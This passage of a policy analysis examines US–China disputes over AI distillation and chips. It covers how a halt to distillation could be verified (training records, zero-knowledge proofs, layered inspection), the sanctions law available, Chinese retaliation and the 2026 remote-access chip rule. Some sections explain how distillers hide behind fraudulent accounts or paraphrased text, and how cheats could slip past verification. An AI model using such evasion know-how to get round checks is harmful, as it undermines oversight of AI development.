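Beijing can refuse to let in chips that report to American servers, but it has no veto over chips in Malaysia, which matter most for smuggling. Its objection therefore matters more for the H200s that Washington is willing to license. Buyers elsewhere may also dislike being tracked and turn to Huawei.

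### What could show that a laboratory had stopped distilling?

American providers already have one source of evidence in their own logs, which they can read without China's permission. The two governments have no known arrangement for sharing such evidence. They could model one on the 2015 hacking agreement, in which each side promised to answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Washington could give a Chinese regulator the payment details and timings for one network of suspicious accounts, and the regulator could find out who had paid for the accounts.

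This could confirm a breach but not compliance. If suspicious traffic fell after an agreement, the laboratories might have stopped distilling or become better at hiding it. The same doubt applies to FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions.

Inspectors could instead audit the laboratory's training data. They would have to be sure they were seeing all of it, since a laboratory could show them one dataset and train on another. They would also have to recognise text generated by the model being distilled. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers translated OpenAI's answers before using them, and an inspector who found the translations without an explanation would see ordinary mathematics in Chinese.

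Statistical tests can look for traces of particular data in a finished model without its developer's help. Older tests, called membership inference attacks, check whether a given text was in the training set. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) calls them statistically unsound for tracing where data came from, because of their high error rates. The paper proposes having the model generate many examples and comparing their overall pattern with that of the protected data. At best, a match would strengthen a suspicion that the model was trained on that data.

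### Proving how a model was trained

A laboratory could instead keep a tamper-proof record of its training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that stores a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each training update, and a hash (a short code computed from the data) of the text used in that step. The system links the records with digital signatures so that later changes can be detected, and reruns randomly chosen steps to check that they give the recorded result.

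Random reruns follow the same arithmetic as checks on returned chips. If the system reruns 1 per cent of steps and a cheat has falsified ten, it will probably miss them all. If the cheat has falsified 500, the system has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The fingerprints are meant to stop a cheat from concentrating a large hidden change in a few places. An inspector can also compare the published weights with the end of the record, which should expose an extra round of training that the laboratory left out of the record.

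The system made training at most 19 per cent slower on a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest that Liu and Sharma tested. Leading Chinese models are hundreds of times larger. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust one another's papers. Its fast version relies on disguised software that runs on the trainer's own computers, and they assume that the trainer can't break it, which is a much bolder assumption when the trainer is a national champion backed by its government.

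Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust, because they let a developer prove mathematically that it followed a procedure without revealing the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, treats proofs of training as early prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a 72-billion-parameter model would take about two hours, and a fine-tuning run of several thousand updates would take more than a year.

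Even faster proofs would leave the hardest problem unsolved, because they can show that a model was trained on a particular set of data but not where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. An American provider could ask whether particular answers from its model appear in the record, but the hashes match only exact text, so a laboratory that had paraphrased the answers could truthfully say no.

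Beijing has accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, so it would presumably want the same access in return. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to let inspectors appointed with China's agreement query their training records. The two companies might well resist this as strongly as any Chinese laboratory would.

### Six layers, mostly unbuilt

Much of the research on checking international AI agreements builds on a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. The idea is to account for the work done by large groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of that work in a second data centre that both sides trusted. If the register was accurate and accounted for almost all the available chip-hours, the owner could not also have carried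 out a large forbidden training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six fairly independent layers of evidence, so cheats who got past one would still have to get past the rest. Security features inside the chips could log what they run, devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and sensors could check whether a data centre's power use matches its declared work. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering.

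The layers that depend on people could start soonest. Some chips already have basic security features that protect their owners against hackers, but nobody has a proven system that uses these features to check a treaty. The cable devices and sensors need years of design and testing, including attempts by experts to fool them. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get round the technical layers until that work was done.

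Whistleblowers might be particularly useful against distillation, because a campaign with thousands of accounts involves many people. But a Chinese engineer who reported a campaign to Washington could face prosecution at home, so a whistleblower scheme would need Beijing to protect people who inform on its leading companies.

The bigger difficulty is that Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Distillation needs far less. Suppose that a laboratory fine-tunes a model with 72 billion parameters on 6.4 billion tokens, the size of the dataset behind DeepSeek's R1. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ChatBIT, one pass through the data takes

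$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (6.4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A single server with eight H100 chips could do that in about ten days. The laboratory could also mix the distilled text into the main training of a new model, where 6.4 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it.

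### Why small military jobs leave almost nothing to inspect

Military fine-tuning can be even smaller. A job the size of ChatBIT's, about nine hours on one A100 chip, would use 3.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 20 kilometres. The base model, the training data and the result would all fit on a memory stick, and if the developers used low-rank adaptation, the changes to the weights would take up about 60 megabytes.

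Suppose Beijing accepted the full system of monitoring in a data centre with 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month, the chips could run for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of that, which would be an excellent result, the missing 1 per cent would be enough for 8,000 training jobs of ChatBIT's size. If they accounted for 99.99 per cent, the remainder would still be enough for 80 such jobs.

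The PLA could fine-tune a model on one server in an office, without using a monitored data centre. To find that server, inspectors would need the right to enter military buildings across China, and no major power is likely to grant a rival that right. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared sites, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. That programme needed specialised plants and equipment, whereas fine-tuning needs the kind of server that thousands of Chinese companies already own.

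Baker and colleagues describe one technical method that might let inspectors check small-scale uses of a powerful model. Its developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with special security features could run it, which would let inspectors trace every use. But this works only if the model's weights have never leaked or been published, which rules out Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

That leaves intelligence agencies and defectors. American agencies might learn of a particular project, but they could rarely reveal how they knew, and Beijing would deny the accusation. A lack of such reports would be very weak evidence that China was complying.

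### The three demands compared

A promise on chip smuggling is the only one of the three that could be checked reasonably well with existing methods, and most of the checking would take place outside China.

| Demand | Observable sign | Access needed | Likely error | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End chip smuggling | Servers missing from their declared site abroad | The buyer and the host government | Inspectors count dummies; honest chips answer too slowly | Inspections in use; Nvidia's location software in early use |
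| End chip smuggling | Licensed chips missing from a declared site in China | MOFCOM and the Chinese buyer | The buyer prepares for an announced visit | In use on a small scale |
| End unauthorised distillation | Suspicious traffic to American models | American providers' logs | Well-hidden accounts go unnoticed | In use by companies; no known sharing with Beijing |
| End unauthorised distillation | American models' answers in training records | Chinese laboratories, and probably American ones in return | Paraphrased text escapes the search | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
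| End military fine-tuning | A few chip-hours and a small file | Closed PLA networks | Inspectors miss nearly every breach | No workable method |

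## What sanctions are available, and what could China do in return?

Catching a Chinese laboratory in a breach achieves little unless the United States can penalise it for the breach. American law offers several penalties, most of which don't require proof of a crime. That matters for distillation because no American law clearly makes distillation a crime.

### Is distillation illegal?

The simplest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers agree not to use the models' answers to build competing models, so the companies can sue a customer who does. But Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that a breach of contract isn't automatically a crime. The company would also have to prove who acted, through which account, with what intent, and what measurable harm resulted. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* adds that contract terms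 generally bind only the parties to the contract. A laboratory that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Even a company that won in an American court would have trouble collecting damages from a defendant whose assets are in China.

Copyright is a poor basis for action against distillation, because a distiller never sees the model's code and American copyright protects AI-written text only if a human contributed enough of the authorship. Sokhansanj also dismisses patents in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), since querying a model doesn't copy a patented method and the leading laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

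Trade-secret law matters more, because American officials call distillation theft and one sanctions statute depends on the theft of trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's weights could qualify, but a distiller doesn't obtain them, and the model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. American law also expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares a distiller to a competitor who buys a product and studies it, but also gives the counter-argument that distillation targets reasoning that cost billions of dollars to develop.

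The most useful precedent for the American laboratories is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes from a website. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling covers distillation, because the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code.

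Sokhansanj thought the trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning. In July he saw no evidence that they had, but by October there was some. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic alleged distillers were extracting Claude's reasoning on a large scale, and that it stopped older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A distiller who recovered reasoning that Anthropic hides from its customers would have got around a real effort to keep it secret. The claim therefore looks stronger than it did in July, but American courts have yet to settle it.

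Prosecutors would probably do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the Act merely by using access they already have for an improper purpose. This helps a distiller with a valid account, but it helps much less if Anthropic closes the account and the distiller comes back under false names. Sokhansanj compares coming back this way to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who got past a public website's checks by entering other people's credentials. On this theory, the case against a distiller would depend more on its fraudulent accounts than on the number of answers it collected.

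Fraud committed in a distillation campaign may well be criminal, but training a model on the outputs probably isn't. That distinction is awkward for American negotiators, because Chinese officials have offered to act only against intellectual-property theft and can now cite American lawyers who doubt that distillation is theft.

### Sanctions that don't need a crime

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. The usual test is whether a company's activities are contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that a company can be listed without having broken an export rule, so distillation could be grounds for listing even if it is lawful.

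Once a company is on the list, BIS usually refuses to license supplies to it. Americans may still deal with the company in other ways, though BIS advises caution. Banks may transfer money to it if the payment isn't connected to an unlawful transaction.

The Entity List restricts what suppliers send to a company, not what customers get from it, so Axios went too far when it wrote in July that listing Chinese AI laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that two major American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models. The listing didn't prevent the distillation that Anthropic and the American agencies allege, either.

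Blocking sanctions are much harsher. The president can impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Against a Chinese laboratory, they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing agreements, as Just Security noted in its article on the House bill. The Treasury also blocks any company at least half owned by blocked parties, so a laboratory couldn't avoid the sanctions by using a subsidiary.

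The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The president must choose at least five penalties from a list that includes blocking. This law matches the administration's language about theft, but it is the easiest for a sanctioned company to contest, because distillation may not involve a trade secret. IAPS wants Congress to solve this by deeming identified distillers to have committed significant trade-secret theft. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits and give AI companies broad rights over what others learn from their models.

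The Commerce Department can also block transactions in information technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024 and against Chinese technology in connected cars in January 2025. Just Security suggests using it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department would have to show that the models are a security risk to their users, which is a separate issue from how developers trained them.

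Congress could also stop the government from buying or using Chinese models. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Pentagon and names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers models trained in large part on the named developers' outputs, so an American company that had distilled Alibaba's Qwen could lose its military customers.

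The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The Entity List committee would have to vote on each offender and on certain majority-owned affiliates. The bill would allow blocking sanctions but not require them.

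The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April 2026, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. As of early December it had not become law. Even if Trump signed it by the end of the month, the first assessment would not be due until late June 2027. The executive branch can already use the Entity List and emergency sanctions without the bill.

The June 2026 edition of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies names 188 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Jamison's *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Inclusion doesn't by itself impose sanctions or prohibit trade, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains, and the list concerns military links, not distillation. Alibaba still sued on 23 June, arguing that its inclusion had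 "no basis in fact or law", according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

### What would listing Moonshot cut off?

Moonshot is the most likely test case, because the White House has accused it of distilling Claude and of using banned chips. If BIS put it on the Entity List, Moonshot would lose less than one might expect, because it already needs a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips and, since November 2026, to rent large amounts of computing power on them abroad. The listing would extend the licence requirement to weaker chips and to ordinary American software and equipment. Some banks and suppliers would probably stop dealing with Moonshot altogether to avoid the risk.

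The listing also couldn't withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model, from circulation. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that anyone can download the 1.56-terabyte weights from Hugging Face. A start-up that runs K3 on its own servers sends nothing to Moonshot, so BIS has no reason under the Entity List to object.

Resellers are more exposed because K3's licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Almost every cloud company that resells models is above that threshold. The Entity List would still allow such an agreement if the cloud company sent Moonshot no controlled software or technology. Blocking sanctions would forbid the agreement, so Moonshot's attempt to earn money from resellers of its free model has made it easier to sanction.

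Downloads of open weights are harder to block. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, suggests that they could count as transfers of information, which the emergency powers law exempts from sanctions.

| Activity | If Moonshot is on the Entity List | If the Treasury blocks Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot buys American chips | Needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Banned |
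| A cloud company pays Moonshot to resell K3 | Allowed, if it supplies no controlled items | Banned |
| A firm downloads K3 for its own use | Allowed | Unsettled |
| A firm runs a copy it already has | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Moonshot queries Claude through false accounts | Still hard to detect | Still hard to detect |

Losing computing power would hurt Moonshot most. It usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot could already lose that computing under the November rule, whether or not it distils. Under the compliance test set out earlier, a penalty deters a firm only to the extent that the firm could avoid it by complying, so each restriction that Washington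 imposes on all Chinese developers leaves it with less to threaten against a particular offender.

Washington might get more from sanctioning the companies that sell fraudulent accounts. Some of them operate outside China, and blocking sanctions would make it harder for the sellers to get the working payment cards and access to American services they need.

### Has Washington listed anyone for distillation?

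The threat of sanctions dates from the week of 22 July 2026, when the White House accused Moonshot of exploiting American technology, as Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bessent wrote on X that if Chinese firms' covert campaigns crossed the line into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". He didn't explain where the line was. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* noted that BIS's investigation into Moonshot's chips could also lead to an Entity List designation.

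No listing for distillation followed. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures* found none as of 28 July. The agencies' September advisory named six firms but penalised none, and Zhou found no change by 15 October. No such listing has come to light since. BIS did list Megaspeed and six other companies, but in the dispute over chips.

### Why has Washington held back?

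Officials were avoiding sanctions listings of Chinese companies long before the Moonshot affair. In June, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had never published the additions. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing were Chinese firms in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI. According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

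Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace it would have made about seven rounds of additions from October 2025 to 26 June 2026, but it added nobody from any country. The pause did harm well outside AI. Companies waiting to be listed included suppliers of parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, and many of these companies' American suppliers had probably never heard of them.

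Just Security's case for optional sanctions, which a president can withhold in return for better behaviour, depends on China believing the threat. The handling of DeepSeek shows the weakness of this argument, because the US government completed the paperwork to list the company but then didn't act on it for months, apparently without getting any commitment from DeepSeek in exchange. Reuters reported this in June, five weeks before Bessent's warning, and it presumably made Beijing take the threat of sanctions less seriously.

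American businesses are another restraint. Nearly 200 start-ups urged the government in July not to cut off Chinese open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that excellent open models should be used. American cloud companies worry about the cost of checking their customers against new lists. A listing wouldn't affect most firms that use Chinese models, but many would have to pay lawyers to confirm that. Even OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, has not fully sided with the White House. When asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, its co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios it was "definitely a technical issue".

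Trump's advisers disagree about how much the government should do. Kratsios, Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused Chinese companies of theft in July. By October David Sacks was suggesting that the laboratories' own defences reduced the need for government action.

There are also signs of friction over who controls export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say publicly that others wrote their rules. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted to show that the department that negotiates with Beijing supported the new curbs. Either way, Bessent now has a large say in both the trade truce and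 the chip controls, and he can trade one against the other.

### What has Beijing threatened?

China's Ministry of Commerce answered Bessent on 27 July. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests. It didn't name the measures. The ministry cited the American start-ups' letter, so Beijing knows that sanctions would be unpopular with part of American industry.

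China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also noted that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, apparently implying that there was no time to copy them. This defence is weak, given how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model.

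The second warning came on 9 September, the day after the American agencies published their advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of countering distillation. Doing nothing would now be more embarrassing for the ministry, because it had tied its response to the step Bessent had threatened, whereas its July warning had allowed it to decide that a particular sanction did no substantive harm.

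### China's means of reply

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over rare-earth exports. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and American makers of cars, weapons and electronics need the magnets that contain them. Chinese officials can refuse or delay export licences for one company or a whole industry.

China used this power on a small scale in June 2026, about two weeks after the Pentagon expanded its list of military companies, and the ministry said it was responding to that list. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names the targets, which include the drone maker Red Cat, Oshkosh Defense, and two firms trying to rebuild American production of rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Chinese exporters may not sell them dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Like American controls, the ban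 also applies to people in other countries who pass Chinese-made items on to them.

On the same day, China's Ministry of Finance barred state bodies from buying 46 American companies' products in certain projects. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the two measures to have little immediate commercial effect. If the Pentagon's list drew this response even though it forbids almost nothing by itself, listing Moonshot would probably draw a response at least as strong.

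The unreliable entity list is a broader punishment because it bars listed foreign companies from trading with China or making new investments there. China put 11 American entities on it in April 2025, during that spring's tariff fight, and placed 16 on its export control list the same month. It later suspended both measures as part of the truce.

China's closest equivalent to American blocking sanctions is its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. JD Supra's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts the law's sanctions list among three that China has created since 2020 and used increasingly often. Under the law, the government can freeze a target's assets in China, refuse visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with the target. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who helps to carry out foreign sanctions against them. If an American bank with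 a Shanghai office closed the accounts of a Chinese laboratory under US blocking sanctions, it could therefore face a lawsuit in China for complying with American law.

Chinese regulators can also investigate American firms. In September 2025 the competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law, and the next month it opened a case against Qualcomm. According to the United States, China agreed in the Busan truce to end such cases against chip companies, but it could open new ones.

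China would hurt itself least by retaliating with bans on American products it wants to replace anyway. In 2023 Chinese regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from Micron, which had Chinese competitors. Barring Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips would hurt Chinese AI laboratories as well as Nvidia.

Beijing sometimes goes beyond threats. On 24 July 2026, three days before the first warning about distillation, it cut 14 European companies off from Chinese dual-use goods and explicitly linked the ban to new European Union sanctions, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

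Almost none of the cost of Chinese retaliation would fall on the companies that complain about distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so they have little business there to lose. The cost would fall on chipmakers, manufacturers, defence contractors and farmers, who have no complaint against Moonshot and have their own lobbyists.

### How retaliation changed American policy in 2025

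The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 closed a large gap in the Entity List, because until then a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule covered any company at least half owned by listed owners, counting their shares together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a supplier and another owned 20 per cent, the supplier was covered. Koren and Spicher estimate that the rule newly restricted 20,000 companies in China alone.

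Ten days later, China announced rare-earth controls that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, even between countries outside China. Officials would have judged applications involving advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff in reply, but after the Busan truce BIS suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks.

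China suspended its October controls in return, but most of them had not yet taken effect, while the United States gave up a rule that was already in effect. The United States also stopped adding new companies to the Entity List that autumn. This freeze isn't in the White House's account of the Busan deal, so American officials apparently went further than they had agreed to in writing. Even if Trump wanted a trade deal anyway, it is hard to believe that BIS would have dropped its most ambitious rule in years, so soon after issuing it, without the threat to rare-earth supplies.

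The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires. China has paused its main countermeasures for about as long. Two Xinhua notices of 9 November, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), extend the suspension of the April 2025 measures.

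| Suspended measure | Whose | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Trade and investment ban on 11 American entities | China | About 10 January 2027 |
| Dual-use export ban on 16 American entities | China | About 10 January 2027 |
| Some other dual-use controls on exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

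If the affiliates rule returns in January, listing Moonshot or DeepSeek would also cover any subsidiary in which the listed company owns at least half. Until then, BIS would have to list each subsidiary by name or prove that it was acting as a front.

Fear of retaliation has not stopped every American measure. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, and China's Ministry of Commerce again threatened to respond. Eight days later the ministry instead extended its suspension of some export controls on dual-use items, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. Beijing may have promised the extension before the new controls, or it may not have wanted to spoil the Miami summit. It might be more likely to retaliate against sanctions on a company as prominent as Moonshot or DeepSeek, since it has publicly committed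 to answering them.

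## Have American measures taken without China's consent worked?

The chip controls that Washington announced on 16 November 2026 don't need China's consent, because they apply to chip suppliers and data centres outside China. Nor do Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against distillation, which run on the companies' own servers. Early reports suggest that both are slowing some Chinese developers. But the controls have been in force for only a few weeks, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

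### The rule on overseas computing

Until November, a data centre in Malaysia could rent a Chinese developer the same chips that Nvidia was forbidden to sell it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (the law firm Wiley, 2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. BIS took the same view in 2014. The new rule keeps that position but narrows it by attaching a condition to the chips instead of controlling the rental service directly.

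The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

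The rule covers the advanced data-centre chips that already needed a licence for China, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number processed}$$

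An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. It is about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. The economist Garcia Herrero considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia, with 36,000 B200s, would be more than 100 times the threshold.

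A developer could still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same training run would take about five months on 760 chips. But today's leading models need far more computing than V3 did, and a developer that waited many months for each training run would fall behind.

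Exporters need licences, and the owner or operator of a data centre must also apply for one if the centre takes on large Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

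The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The table shows how the two requirements apply together to new shipments.

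| Where the chips go | What they will do there | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Serve only Malaysian customers | Yes |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Serve only American customers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| German company's data centre in Germany | Rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
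| German company's data centre in Germany | Rent 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No, if it has no other Chinese customers |
| German company's data centre in Germany | Recommend products for a Chinese online shop | No |
| Any data centre in Texas | Rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No |

### What the rule leaves open

The last row is the most surprising: a Chinese company can still use chips in the United States over the internet, because the chips have not been exported. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has quietly allowed this under both Biden and Trump. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, add that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials could inspect a site in Texas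 more easily than one in Johor, but a rule meant to keep Chinese developers from training on American chips makes little sense if they can train on chips located in the United States.

The rule also leaves a gap by counting several data centres together only if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A developer might also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. It couldn't easily train one large model with those chips, because training requires them to exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models for customers or generate training data.

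The rule can slow the training of a new frontier model, but it does almost nothing to stop the smallest jobs. The last step of distillation can run on one server, and military fine-tuning may need only one chip.

The exemption for systems that recommend videos or products, which BIS considers less of a threat to national security, is also hard to police because the same chips can train language models. ByteDance, for example, needs large numbers of chips for both purposes. To comply, an operator would have to know what its tenant was running as well as who the tenant was.

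It is also unclear what happens to existing contracts. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". If BIS acts on those statements, operators may have to defend contracts they signed when BIS's published opinions seemed to permit them. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and BIS may change it.

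### How Southeast Asia reacted

Malaysia had the most to lose, as data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore was more guarded and told Garekar that it was studying the details (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

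BIS gave these governments a reason to cooperate by warning that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed included import restrictions and harsher chip controls.

Suppliers and lenders acted even faster than governments. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and banks put some loans on hold. These companies went further than the rule required, since it allows licences and exempts American buyers. The suppliers may resume shipments once they understand the rule better.

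A property consultant told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that by late November investors had not fled Johor but had become more selective. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, thought that up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had ordered electricity for future AI demand and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. His figure was a guess about unfinished buildings. Data centres with a wider range of customers, such as online shops and social media companies, may suffer much less.

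Some operators are looking for American tenants instead. The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Liquid Compute's price for an hour on a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times. The 7 per cent drop suggests that some Chinese demand disappeared, or that sellers expected it to. But computer hardware prices often fall anyway, and existing Chinese tenants could stay until February.

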